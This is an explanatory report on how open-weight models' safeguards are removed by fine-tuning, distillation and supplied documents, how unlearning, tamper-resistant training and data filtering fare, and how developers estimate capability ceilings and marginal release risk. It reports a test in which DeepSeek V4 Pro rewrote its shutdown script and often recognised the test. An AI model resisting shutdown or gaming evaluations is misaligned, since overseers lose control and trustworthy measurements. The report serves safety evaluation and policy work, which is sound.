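An attacker may not need to remove a model's refusals to use it for cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests CAISI gave it, but it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve the same kind of work without a stated malicious purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American tests. This is partly because developing an exploit can be legitimate security work, so a model trained to refuse it would be less useful to defenders.

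GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were right. CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound on the ease of misuse, because it tried only prompting and did not alter the weights.

Open weights can weaken other models' safeguards too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may be able to use an open-weight model to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models. Such flaws are harder to find through a hosted service, where the provider can monitor what its customers try.

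### What a student takes from its teacher

A student can acquire a teacher's ability without learning to refuse dangerous requests, because distillation covers only the prompts that someone chooses. Suppose a developer collects a closed model's answers to 100,000 programming questions. None of the questions calls for a refusal, so the data contains examples of the skill but no refusals. Likewise, if on-policy distillation uses no dangerous prompts, the student never writes a reply to a dangerous request for the teacher to score. To pass on a teacher's refusals, a developer has to include prompts that the teacher would refuse.

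A student can also pick up unwanted traits from data that seems unrelated to them. In a 2025 paper, *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues made a teacher model favor owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers came to favor owls too. The effect also occurred with harmful tendencies, but it generally disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. Reading the training data would not have revealed the problem. This is a particular concern when developers merge several specialists into one student, since those models usually start from the same checkpoint.

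### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

If a model's refusals are easy to remove, a developer can try to remove the dangerous knowledge itself. Unlearning methods train a finished model to perform badly on a chosen subject while keeping its other abilities. One of them, circuit breaking, trains the model to scramble its internal signals when it processes dangerous text and to keep its usual signals for harmless text.

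These methods work well until someone trains the model again. According to Casper and colleagues, outsiders have consistently undone the best unlearning and safety training within dozens of updates to the model's weights. The knowledge seems to remain in the network in a form the model no longer uses, so a little training can make it available again.

Tamper-resistant training tries to prepare the weights for this. TAR, a method published in 2025, repeatedly simulates an attack during training:

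1. Software copies the current model and fine-tunes the copy for several steps on harmful data.
2. It measures how harmful the copy has become.
3. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage.

The aim is to produce weights that ordinary fine-tuning can't easily turn into a harmful model. SEAM, a related method, is designed so that harmful fine-tuning damages the model. But *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that both methods are vulnerable to simple attacks.

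Developers often report that such defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. Casper and colleagues found in a March 2026 review that the best last only several hundred when other researchers attack them. The defences that last longer tend to make the model less fluent and less knowledgeable. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their experiments partly for this reason and partly because earlier work had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly.

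Developers and outsiders get different results partly because they choose different attacks. A defence may stop fine-tuning at one learning rate (which controls the size of each update) but fail at another. *TamperBench* (2026) runs the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, to make results easier to compare. The attacks include direct fine-tuning, fine-tuning that makes a model easier to trick with particular prompts, and attacks in several languages.

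Reinforcement learning and knowledgeable teachers pose a different kind of challenge. TAR prepares a model only for attacks like those it simulates, and Casper and colleagues point out that such defences have been trained against a narrow range of attacks. They also found that research on tamper resistance had mainly tested fine-tuning. Earlier studies had shown that distillation can weaken a model's safety, but researchers had not yet studied it as an attack on tamper-resistant models. A defence that survives several hundred steps of fine-tuning may therefore be much weaker against someone who can use a strong teacher to correct the student token by token.

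### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

The strongest published resistance comes from leaving dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text about dangerous biology removed.

Their filter worked in two stages. Software first searched every document for terms on a list, and kept any document that contained fewer than two of them. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then judged the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. For the main pre-training data, the team used the list alone, which removed 8.4% of documents. Many of these were harmless, but they preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

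They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. The filtered models did badly on it, with no measurable loss in other subjects. When the team then fine-tuned them on text about biological threats, the models substantially resisted the training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected only by methods applied after pre-training.

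That is a large improvement in resistance, but not a large obstacle. 300 million tokens is about 0.05% of the text O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding enough good training data may be harder, though they say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is. A knowledgeable teacher model that will write the data would remove much of that obstacle.

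The main result is for ordinary fine-tuning on text, so it doesn't measure resistance to reinforcement learning or to a teacher that adapts to the student. Filtering should work better against reinforcement learning alone, because a model that really lacks the knowledge will produce few correct attempts to reward. A teacher is a greater threat because it can supply the knowledge the filter removed.

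Search tools are another way around the filter. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt, the filtered models could use it. This is a serious weakness now that people routinely give models access to the web. Circuit breaking helped, so the team combined it with filtering. But no defence they tested withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents. Reinforcement learning might make this weakness worse, because it can teach a model to search better without adding dangerous knowledge to its weights.

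How well filtering works also depends on how cleanly developers can separate dangerous material from the rest of the data. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best for whole fields of science, and less well for narrow topics or for attitudes such as a willingness to help with harmful requests. They also note that OpenAI found filtering ineffective in a test on gpt-oss. Such differences in results are hard to explain because developers often don't say how much data they removed.

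Hacking is a particularly difficult case because the same knowledge is useful to both attackers and defenders, and much of it is knowledge of how software works. Moonshot removed security data from the later training of a model that already knew a great deal, and the model still succeeded at four out of five exploit tasks. A developer could also filter the pre-training data, but removing everything useful to a hacker would remove a lot of what makes the model good at programming.

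### Distilling a model after unlearning

Developers have to filter training data before pre-training, so one that discovers a dangerous ability later would have to retrain the model from scratch. Distillation may be a cheaper alternative. The developer first applies unlearning to the finished model, which suppresses the ability but leaves traces of it in the weights. It then trains a new network to imitate the suppressed model. The new network is trained only on the old one's outputs, which no longer display the dangerous ability, so it has little opportunity to learn that ability.

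Lee, Foote and colleagues tested this in a 2025 paper, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, and found that a student with random starting weights learned the teacher's wanted abilities but not the unwanted ones. To save computing, they also tried starting from a copy of the suppressed model with random noise added to its weights. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge, but the student then needs more training to recover everything else. At the strongest setting, on small language and arithmetic tasks, the result resisted retraining about as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80% as much computing. The method also made unlearning more robust on the WMDP questions.

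The tests measured how quickly ordinary fine-tuning could restore the lost ability, which is the right way to check whether knowledge is gone or only hidden. They are less informative about an attacker with a strong teacher, who doesn't need to recover anything from the old weights. That attacker can use the teacher to train the student on the subject again, because the student has kept the general abilities it needs to learn. Cost is also a problem for the largest models, since even 60% of the computing for a new pre-training run would be a major expense for a developer that has just finished one.

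## How can a developer measure what others could make of a model?

Safeguards built into the weights can slow attackers, but a determined attacker will probably get past them. A developer that wants to publish a model therefore needs to know the model's capability ceiling, which is the most that a specified actor with a specified budget could make the released model do. The definition has to include the actor and the budget because someone with unlimited money could make almost any model dangerous, even if they had to retrain it from scratch.

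Few developers have published such a measurement. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release.

### Malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers estimated what an attacker could make of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models the company was about to release. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good reinforcement learning software, the means to collect data in a dangerous field, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train it a good deal further. To estimate the result, the researchers trained gpt-oss-120b with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods.

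The first step used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought its refusal rate close to zero and, with a little tuning, did not lower its score on general science questions.

For biology, the researchers then trained the model to use a web browser while it reasoned, because OpenAI had already found that browsing substantially improves results on biology tests. They also gave it specialist questions, some from OpenAI's internal collections. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they added practice at that.

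The table compares the trained model with experts and with o3, the closed model OpenAI used as its main yardstick. Most of the expert scores come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Biology test | Expert score | Trained gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | about 20% | above | below |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | between the two | one point above |
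| ProtocolQA (errors in published procedures) | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | below both | below |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished procedures) | 36.4% (80th percentile) | below | below |

The trained model was generally slightly stronger than the best open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek's R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. On the long written answers, its scores were too close to those of all three models to show a difference. Its clearest lead was on TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss had beaten the others even before the extra training. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average across these, the trained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with a browser.

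For cybersecurity, the researchers used capture-the-flag exercises, in which the contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. The model trained on 264 of these with a command line, standard security tools and a browser that blocked sites with solutions. On professional-level exercises it had not seen, it scored slightly higher than the original gpt-oss, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI reports that it scored three percentage points below o3. The researchers also tested models on five simulated networks, and none broke into any of them without hints.

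Most of the gain in biology had come from removing refusals and adding the browser, and neither helped with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks. The trained model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. The model usually failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in such general skills.

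OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the trained model did not reach the level the company calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers also concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what open-weight models could already do in biology but would not substantially advance it. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

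The cybersecurity result is weaker evidence of a low ceiling than it may appear. The researchers acknowledge that their training data was small and included no newly discovered flaws in real software. Surge AI's run on Kimi K2.7 Code also started from a model with extensive training in its field, and it produced large gains on several tests using 1,700 tasks. The zero scores on the simulated networks are also inconclusive. OpenAI ran 30 trials, and 30 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 9.5%. At that rate, more than half of all groups of eight attempts would contain a success, so reinforcement learning would have plenty of successes to reinforce.

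The researchers did not test whether further pre-training would make gpt-oss more capable in biology. OpenAI had used only about half of several biology datasets when it pre-trained the model, and an attacker could train it on similar material. The researchers think this would bring no quick gains, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model that OpenAI had trained without that reduction. But they list the lack of further pre-training among the ways their experiment may have fallen short.

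### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to check its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR published its account in October 2025. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval of the text, and at OpenAI's request METR removed a reference to differences between an early draft of the study and the published version. METR says this did not change its conclusions.

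METR reviewed the experiment's design but did not test gpt-oss itself. It read a draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data, and records of tests on a maliciously fine-tuned version of o4-mini, the model on which OpenAI had first tried the method. OpenAI asked only for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. The review did not cover whether to release the weights.

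METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the experts on the other three biology tests that OpenAI used at the time, so a model's score on ProtocolQA could decide whether it counted as High. OpenAI's version of the test overestimated performance, so the company corrected it and retested all the models. OpenAI also added the practice at finding errors in procedures, stated its assumptions about the attacker, and separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability.

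METR considers five of its six urgent requests met and the sixth partly met. OpenAI turned down some of the reviewers' proposals, including one to use a stronger harness in every test, with the model making several attempts and choosing the best. OpenAI had tried this in part of the cybersecurity work and expected little benefit from doing it in every test.

OpenAI only partly met one request, which was for clear criteria for calling a model High. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them or the reasons for them. Without them, outsiders can't tell how close gpt-oss came to High. On the tacit-knowledge test, for example, the trained model beat the 80th-percentile expert but fell short of the expert consensus, so whether it reached the threshold depends on which of the two OpenAI uses.

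### Choosing the actor, the methods and the tools

Anyone who repeats this kind of test has to decide whom to imitate. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers can fine-tune on a single machine, professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it, and well-resourced actors have data, money and computing comparable to the original developer's. A professional team can publish its improved version for ordinary users to use, so it isn't enough to test only for the kind of actor most likely to cause harm. The test should therefore assume the budget of the richest actor who might plausibly publish or leak the result, even if that actor means no harm.

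OpenAI assumed a large budget by the standards of outside projects. At $2.50 per chip-hour, a million dollars buys 400,000 hours, more than 40 times what DeepSWE-Preview took. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, or about $5 million at the same price. At the upper end of a seven-figure budget, the imagined attacker could therefore afford the computing needed to build such a model, but would lack the expertise.

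Companies can spend more than this, as Cursor did on Composer 2. METR notes that its review did not cover such cases, and gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss heavily for its own research and then publishes the weights.

The test also has to cover the methods the actor would use. OpenAI's researchers relied mainly on reinforcement learning. For cybersecurity they also tried imitation, training the model on successful attempts by an early version of o3. This did not improve the results, even when gpt-oss first reworded the examples in its own style. They do not describe using on-policy distillation. Casper and colleagues list other ways of changing a model that can make it less safe, including merging it with another model and removing some of its weights. They add that nobody yet knows which of these a thorough test must include.

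The model with the highest score is not always the best teacher. Li and colleagues found that a larger teacher can fail to improve a student when it has had no training that the student lacks, so one failed distillation run is weak evidence of how capable the student could become. A developer should try several teachers, including models that specialise in the dangerous field.

Tools can increase what a model can do without any training. OpenAI gave its models a browser and a command line in a simple harness. It cites work in which a more elaborate harness, with a lead agent that delegates tasks to other agents, did better at hacking. It also mentions specialist software and combining several models as ways to get more out of gpt-oss.

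Then there is the number of attempts. OpenAI's main measure for the hacking exercises was pass@12. To estimate the effect of more attempts, the researchers fitted this curve:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success in one attempt and $\alpha$ allows for attempts that fail in the same way. Attempts are fully independent when $\alpha = 1$, while at $\alpha = 0.5$, 100 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones. On this curve, the model would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve 75% of them. The researchers point out that that many attempts may be practical for someone privately searching public code for flaws, but much less so for an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. In biology, having several copies of the model answer a multiple-choice question and taking the most common answer brought no improvement.

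However it is designed, a training experiment can prove only that a given score is attainable. Tse and colleagues describe simulated tampering as a way to get a tighter upper bound on a model's worst behaviour. That description is reasonable for what users can get by prompting alone, but the result is only a lower bound on what they can get by further training, because someone may find a better recipe.

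### The same computing spent in two ways

Two testers with the same budget can reach very different answers, as the published figures from Thinking Machines show. On-policy distillation raised its student's AIME 2024 score from 60% to 70% for about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations. Suppose a tester had instead spent that computing on more imitation, beyond the 400,000 answers that the student had already learned from:

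1. Training on the first 400,000 answers took 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 9.5 × 10¹⁴ per prompt.
2. At that rate, 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations pay for about 180,000 more prompts, for a total of 580,000.
3. Thinking Machines found that the score rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of prompts, and estimated that it would reach 70% at 2 million, five times the original number.

The predicted score is therefore

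$$60 + 10 \times \frac{\ln(580{,}000 / 400{,}000)}{\ln 5} \approx 62.3$$

The tester who continued with imitation would report a ceiling of about 62%, and the one who switched to on-policy distillation would report 70%. On a 30-problem test, the first tester's gain is less than one problem and the second's is three.

This calculation assumes that someone has already published the teacher's answers. If the teacher has to generate them first, each prompt takes about three times as much compute, and the gain from imitation falls below one point. Measuring compute in chip-hours instead of operations would also shrink the gain, to a little over one point.

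The curve is the least certain assumption. It is extrapolated beyond 400,000 prompts and describes only one student, one dataset and one small test. A different dataset could change the result completely. DeepSeek trained a model of the same size on answers from R1-0528, and Thinking Machines reports that it scored 86% on the same test, though the number of prompts is unknown. So imitation can beat on-policy distillation if the teacher's answers are good enough.

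The example shows that testing with only one method can greatly understate the abilities others could give a model, even with a realistic budget. It doesn't show that a tester should always use on-policy distillation. A careful tester would try several methods on a small scale, spend most of the budget on the one that works best, and report the highest score.

### Comparing improved models with improved rivals

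A developer usually wants to know how its model would compare with those that people can already download. This requires the same treatment for every model. OpenAI's biology tests did not meet that standard, as its researchers acknowledge:

| Model | Refusals | Browser | Extra training in biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, maliciously fine-tuned | removed by training | yes | yes |
| R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking | bypassed with special prompts | no | no |
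| o3 | removed by training | yes | no |

Suppose a new model scores 50% as released and 60% after malicious fine-tuning, while an older rival scores 52% as released and would score 61% after the same training. A developer who compared the fine-tuned new model with the rival as released would find an eight-point lead and overestimate how much the release adds to what people can do, since the new model trails by one point when both are fine-tuned. The opposite mistake, comparing the new model as released with a rival that others have already improved, would make the release look safer than it is.

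OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open-weight models was cautious, because the differences in treatment mostly favoured gpt-oss. The researchers say they lacked the resources to fine-tune every rival. As a partial substitute, they included Perplexity's Deep Research, which seems to be a version of DeepSeek's R1 adapted for browsing.

The comparison with o3 is harder to interpret. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals, which the public could not use. They treated its performance as an upper estimate of what people could get from the hosted o3 by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. If people could get much less than that, "below o3" is less reassuring, because gpt-oss could still be more useful to an attacker than the o3 that customers had.

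Even closely related models can respond differently to the same training, as Together AI's versions of Qwen3-32B did, so a developer can't estimate the effect of training by adding the same number of points to each rival's score. If fully training every rival is too expensive, a small run with the same recipe on each would at least show which ones respond to it.

### Testing without the provider's filters

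The provider's filters don't come with the weights, so a developer also has to test the model without those filters. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) shows how much difference the filters can make. DeepSeek commissioned this November assessment of an updated V4 Pro, but Concordia AI reports that DeepSeek had no part in designing the tests or interpreting the results, and that payment did not depend on the results.

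In one test, the model could prevent its own shutdown by rewriting the script that would switch it off. It did so in 40% of the relevant cases without DeepSeek's guardrails and in 12% with them. Under attacks that adapted to the model's replies, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. The guardrails improved its resistance to attack by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. Someone deciding whether to publish the weights should use the results without guardrails. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a DeepSeek policy of 3 December 2026 requires tests without guardrails before the company releases any weights.

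The 40% figure is not a reliable estimate of how the model would behave in real use. Concordia AI found that the model often recognised the shutdown test as a test, and urges caution in interpreting the result. The figure also describes what the model tends to do when it has the opportunity, not the limit of its abilities, and later training by someone else could raise or lower that tendency.

Concordia AI tested V4 Pro through DeepSeek's hosted service, without changing the weights. It found that the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight models in all five areas it examined. These results apply to V4 Pro as DeepSeek trained it. To estimate how far others could raise those abilities, someone would have to train the model further, which an outside evaluator can do only with access to the weights.

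To measure what others could make of a model, a developer has to remove its refusals as well as its filters. The released version of OpenAI's gpt-oss scored about 0% on the long written questions about biological threats because it declined to answer them. After malicious fine-tuning, it beat the human experts. A developer that had tested only the released version might have concluded that the model had no ability in this area. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with and without its safeguards grows with the model's size, so this mistake becomes more serious for larger models.

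### What a test before release cannot cover

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss could not include the teacher models and methods that appeared after the summer of 2025. Better training data, better harnesses and cheaper chips can also increase the most that others can get out of a model after its release.

A company that also develops closed models can use its strongest internal model as a teacher in these tests, in place of the open-weight teachers that outsiders will have later. Open-weight models are about four to seven months behind closed ones in cyberattacks, so in that field this might show what outsiders could do roughly half a year ahead. A developer whose strongest model is the open-weight one has no stronger model to use this way.

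Beyond that, a developer can only leave a safety margin by refusing to publish a model whose best test result comes close to the level the developer considers unacceptable. The size of the margin should depend on how quickly ceilings rise. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) proposed tracking this with the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's original training compute to get the same improvement as a later enhancement brings. If a browser helps a model as much as five times the training compute would have, the gain is five. The paper recommended tracking this gain over time and using it to set safety margins. It also warned that a single enhancement often helps with only a narrow set of tasks, and that researchers knew little about how general the gains are when people combine several.

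A developer can estimate the margin directly by repeating earlier experiments on old models. OpenAI could repeat the gpt-oss experiment with today's methods and teachers, on the same tests and at the same budget. If the new result were ten points higher than the one from 2025, the test before release would have missed ten points of improvement over about 16 months. Ten points would be a reasonable first guess for the margin on the next release, although one model in one field would be weak evidence.

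Developers have so far explained little about how they choose their margins. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one company's promise to test more often, or to lower the score that triggers an alert, if progress makes its "safety buffer" too small. The review gave the company 25% for its account of later enhancements because it did not explain which enhancements it had considered or how it had forecast their effect. The review adds that these enhancements matter more for reasoning models, which people can often improve just by giving them more computing power when they run.

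A margin also has to last longer for an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model can test it every few months and add restrictions when a new method makes it more dangerous. The developer of an open-weight model can't add restrictions after release, so the margin should cover the whole period in which the model could still be useful to an attacker. That period ends only when better models are just as easy to get, which the developer doesn't control.

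Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, so it helps to delay the release. A developer can first offer the model only through its own servers and keep testing it with new methods. It can also let customers fine-tune the hosted model and see how much they improve it. Casper and colleagues note that a developer who offers fine-tuning as a step towards open release would usually not restrict the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse. This could still miss attackers who wait for the weights to be released.

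Retesting remains useful after release. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a model's training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release changes materially. Developers who publish weights should also retest after relevant changes by other people, such as the release of a much better teacher or a method that works on the same family of models. If a new test shows that a published model has become dangerous, the developer can warn the people who would have to defend against it and ask hosting sites to remove the most dangerous versions. The developer can also use the result to decide whether to publish its next model.

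## How much risk does one more release add?

After estimating how capable others could make its model, a developer still has to decide whether that is too capable to publish. Many developers decide by comparing the model with what people can already download. If a published model is nearly as good at hacking, the new one adds little to what an attacker can already do. A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools.

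The idea became central to American policy in 2024. In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden had asked for a report on models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, published the report in July 2024. The NTIA considered the risks and benefits that such models add compared with closed models and other technology. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open-weight models, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

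The risk added by a release depends largely on what people can already use. An open-weight model that can write exploits adds a great deal of risk if people otherwise have only a search engine. If they already have a closed model of equal ability, the release mainly lets them avoid filters and monitoring. If they already have an equally capable open-weight model, it adds almost no risk.

### How far behind open-weight models are

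Researchers usually express how far open-weight models are behind closed ones as a lag, the time since a closed model first matched today's best open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and averaged the daily lag from January to late May. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of task that a model completes half the time. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and measures the time between a closed model first passing a score and an open-weight model doing the same.

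| Estimate | Period | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Progress Index | 93 days |
| Barry | October 2026 | Epoch's index of cyber ability | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | hacking tasks and cyber ranges | 4–7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | January–May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | spring 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
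| *How far behind are open models?* | spring 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Open-weight models' lag is nearly twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones, probably because their developers train more heavily for tests they know. But the private figure may be too high. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower those models' scores. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which could have raised its models' scores.

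The measured lag between open-weight and closed models also depends on what counts as catching up. Edwards and Emberson counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one unless the closed one was significantly better. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score would increase their estimate of the lag from four months to six.

The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so a figure from release day is the smallest. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December.

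All these estimates measure past lags. Someone who defends a hospital's network wants to know when attackers will be able to download the equivalent of today's best closed model, and past lags can predict that only if the pace holds. In June 2026, the company Doubleword extrapolated a trend from one benchmark and projected that the lag would reach zero around 3 December (*Prediction*, 2026), though it warned that a single benchmark might mislead. Raschka's 93-day figure is from that same date but uses a different index.

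A given lag in months also represents a larger gap in ability when closed models improve faster. Mozilla's figures imply that the length of tasks closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models could handle tasks $2^{4.4/5.5} = 1.74$ times as long as open models could. If the doubling time fell to four months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.1 times as long.

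People without a server need a smaller model, so they usually wait longer for the same abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cites a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year.

### What Kimi K3 changed

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own servers on 16 July 2026, with the weights due by 27 July. Before the launch, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites).

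Estimates of the remaining gap varied widely. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who put it at "something approaching a matter of weeks". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3* (2026), thought K3 was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. On Raschka's index, K3 was 95 days behind.

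They could disagree this much partly because K3's abilities were so uneven. Mozilla reports that K3 scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 88.8% for Sol. On GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional work, K3 was 92 Elo points behind Fable 5, so by the standard Elo formula graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. But British and American testers found K3 far behind the best closed models at cyberattacks. NIST notes that its estimate of K3's overall cyber ability is unusually uncertain because it comes from a single benchmark.

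K3's main effect on marginal risk was to raise the baseline, because once its weights were available, another model of the same ability would have added little to what people could download. In hacking, K3 looked like a modest step up from GLM-5.2. But three months later, further post-training had turned it into K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Mythos 5 on three of AISI's ranges. A risk assessment based only on K3's own scores in July would therefore have missed most of what its weights made possible.

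### Why scores can hide what a release adds

Z.ai's models are an even clearer example. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". GLM-5.2 was already public in June, so someone with Z.ai's data, staff and computing power could have raised its ability to at least the level GLM-5.3 had in August. An outsider with fewer resources would have achieved less, but nobody has published a test of how much less.

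The gap between the highest abilities that open-weight and closed models can reach can be larger or smaller than the gap between their published scores. Anyone can train an open-weight model further, which can narrow its gap with a closed model without a new release. But developers of closed models have stronger models that they have not released, so published scores understate their lead.

Two models with equal scores can also differ in how much further training could improve them. Mowshowitz thinks K3 was closer to the frontier in post-training than in pre-training. A model like that already has many of the gains that further training brings. One with excellent pre-training and careless post-training might get the same score but have much more left to gain, which would make it the riskier release.

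Comparing scores also leaves out a new model's value as a teacher. DeepSeek's R1 greatly improved the older Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on its answers, and R1's own scores would not have revealed this. A fuller measure compares the best that people could make from everything available before and after the release:

$$\text{added ability} = \max_{m \in M \cup \{n\}} C(m \mid M \cup \{n\}) \; - \; \max_{m \in M} C(m \mid M)$$

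Here $M$ is the set of models already published, $n$ is the new one, and $C(m \mid M)$ is the capability ceiling of model $m$ for a chosen actor and budget when the models in $M$ can serve as teachers.

Suppose the best published model scores 52 and an outsider could train it to 60. A new model scores 50, but an outsider could train it to 63, or use it as a teacher to bring the old model to 64. Under the formula, releasing the new model adds four points (64 minus 60), although a comparison of released scores would show no increase.

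### Small steps add up

Measuring each release correctly can still give a misleading picture of a series of releases. If five releases each score three points above the last, the frontier rises by 15 points, though no single step looked large. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a rule that permits every small step doesn't limit the total increase.

The danger can also grow faster than the score. Take an attack with ten steps, all of which must succeed, and suppose that each release makes the model three points more reliable at every step, with independent errors:

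| | Each step | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 11% |
| After one release | 83% | 16% |
| After two | 86% | 22% |
| After three | 89% | 31% |
| After four | 92% | 43% |
| After five | 95% | 60% |

The fifth release increases the attacker's chance of success by more than three times as much as the first, although both releases raise the score on a benchmark of single steps by the same amount.

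If two developers publish equally strong models in the same week, each can correctly say that its own release added no risk given the other's, even though the two releases together caused the whole increase in risk.

One remedy is to measure every release against what people could do on a fixed date, and to limit the total rise since then. But once somebody has passed the limit, the rule also blocks models that add nothing to what is already available, so a developer would give up the benefits of publishing without reducing risk.

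Some people oppose early releases partly to set a precedent for stopping more dangerous ones later. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* (2025) that this means a big political fight over a demand its supporters don't fully believe in, for a doubtful gain.

### If rivals will release anyway

The accumulation objection is strongest if holding back one model slows the series of releases. If a rival is about to publish a similar model, holding one back delays the added risk only until the rival publishes.

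That time depends on which developer withholds its model. On Raschka's index, K3.1 Pro still led all open-weight models on 3 December, 29 days after its weights came out. If Moonshot had withheld them, the open-weight frontier would have stayed lower for at least those 29 days. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, on 1 December. Ergo scores 323 to K3.1 Pro's 337, so withholding it would not have lowered the frontier. The argument about rivals is therefore strong for followers but weaker for the leader. Ergo could still add some risk as a teacher for other models, or in a field where it is stronger than K3.1 Pro.

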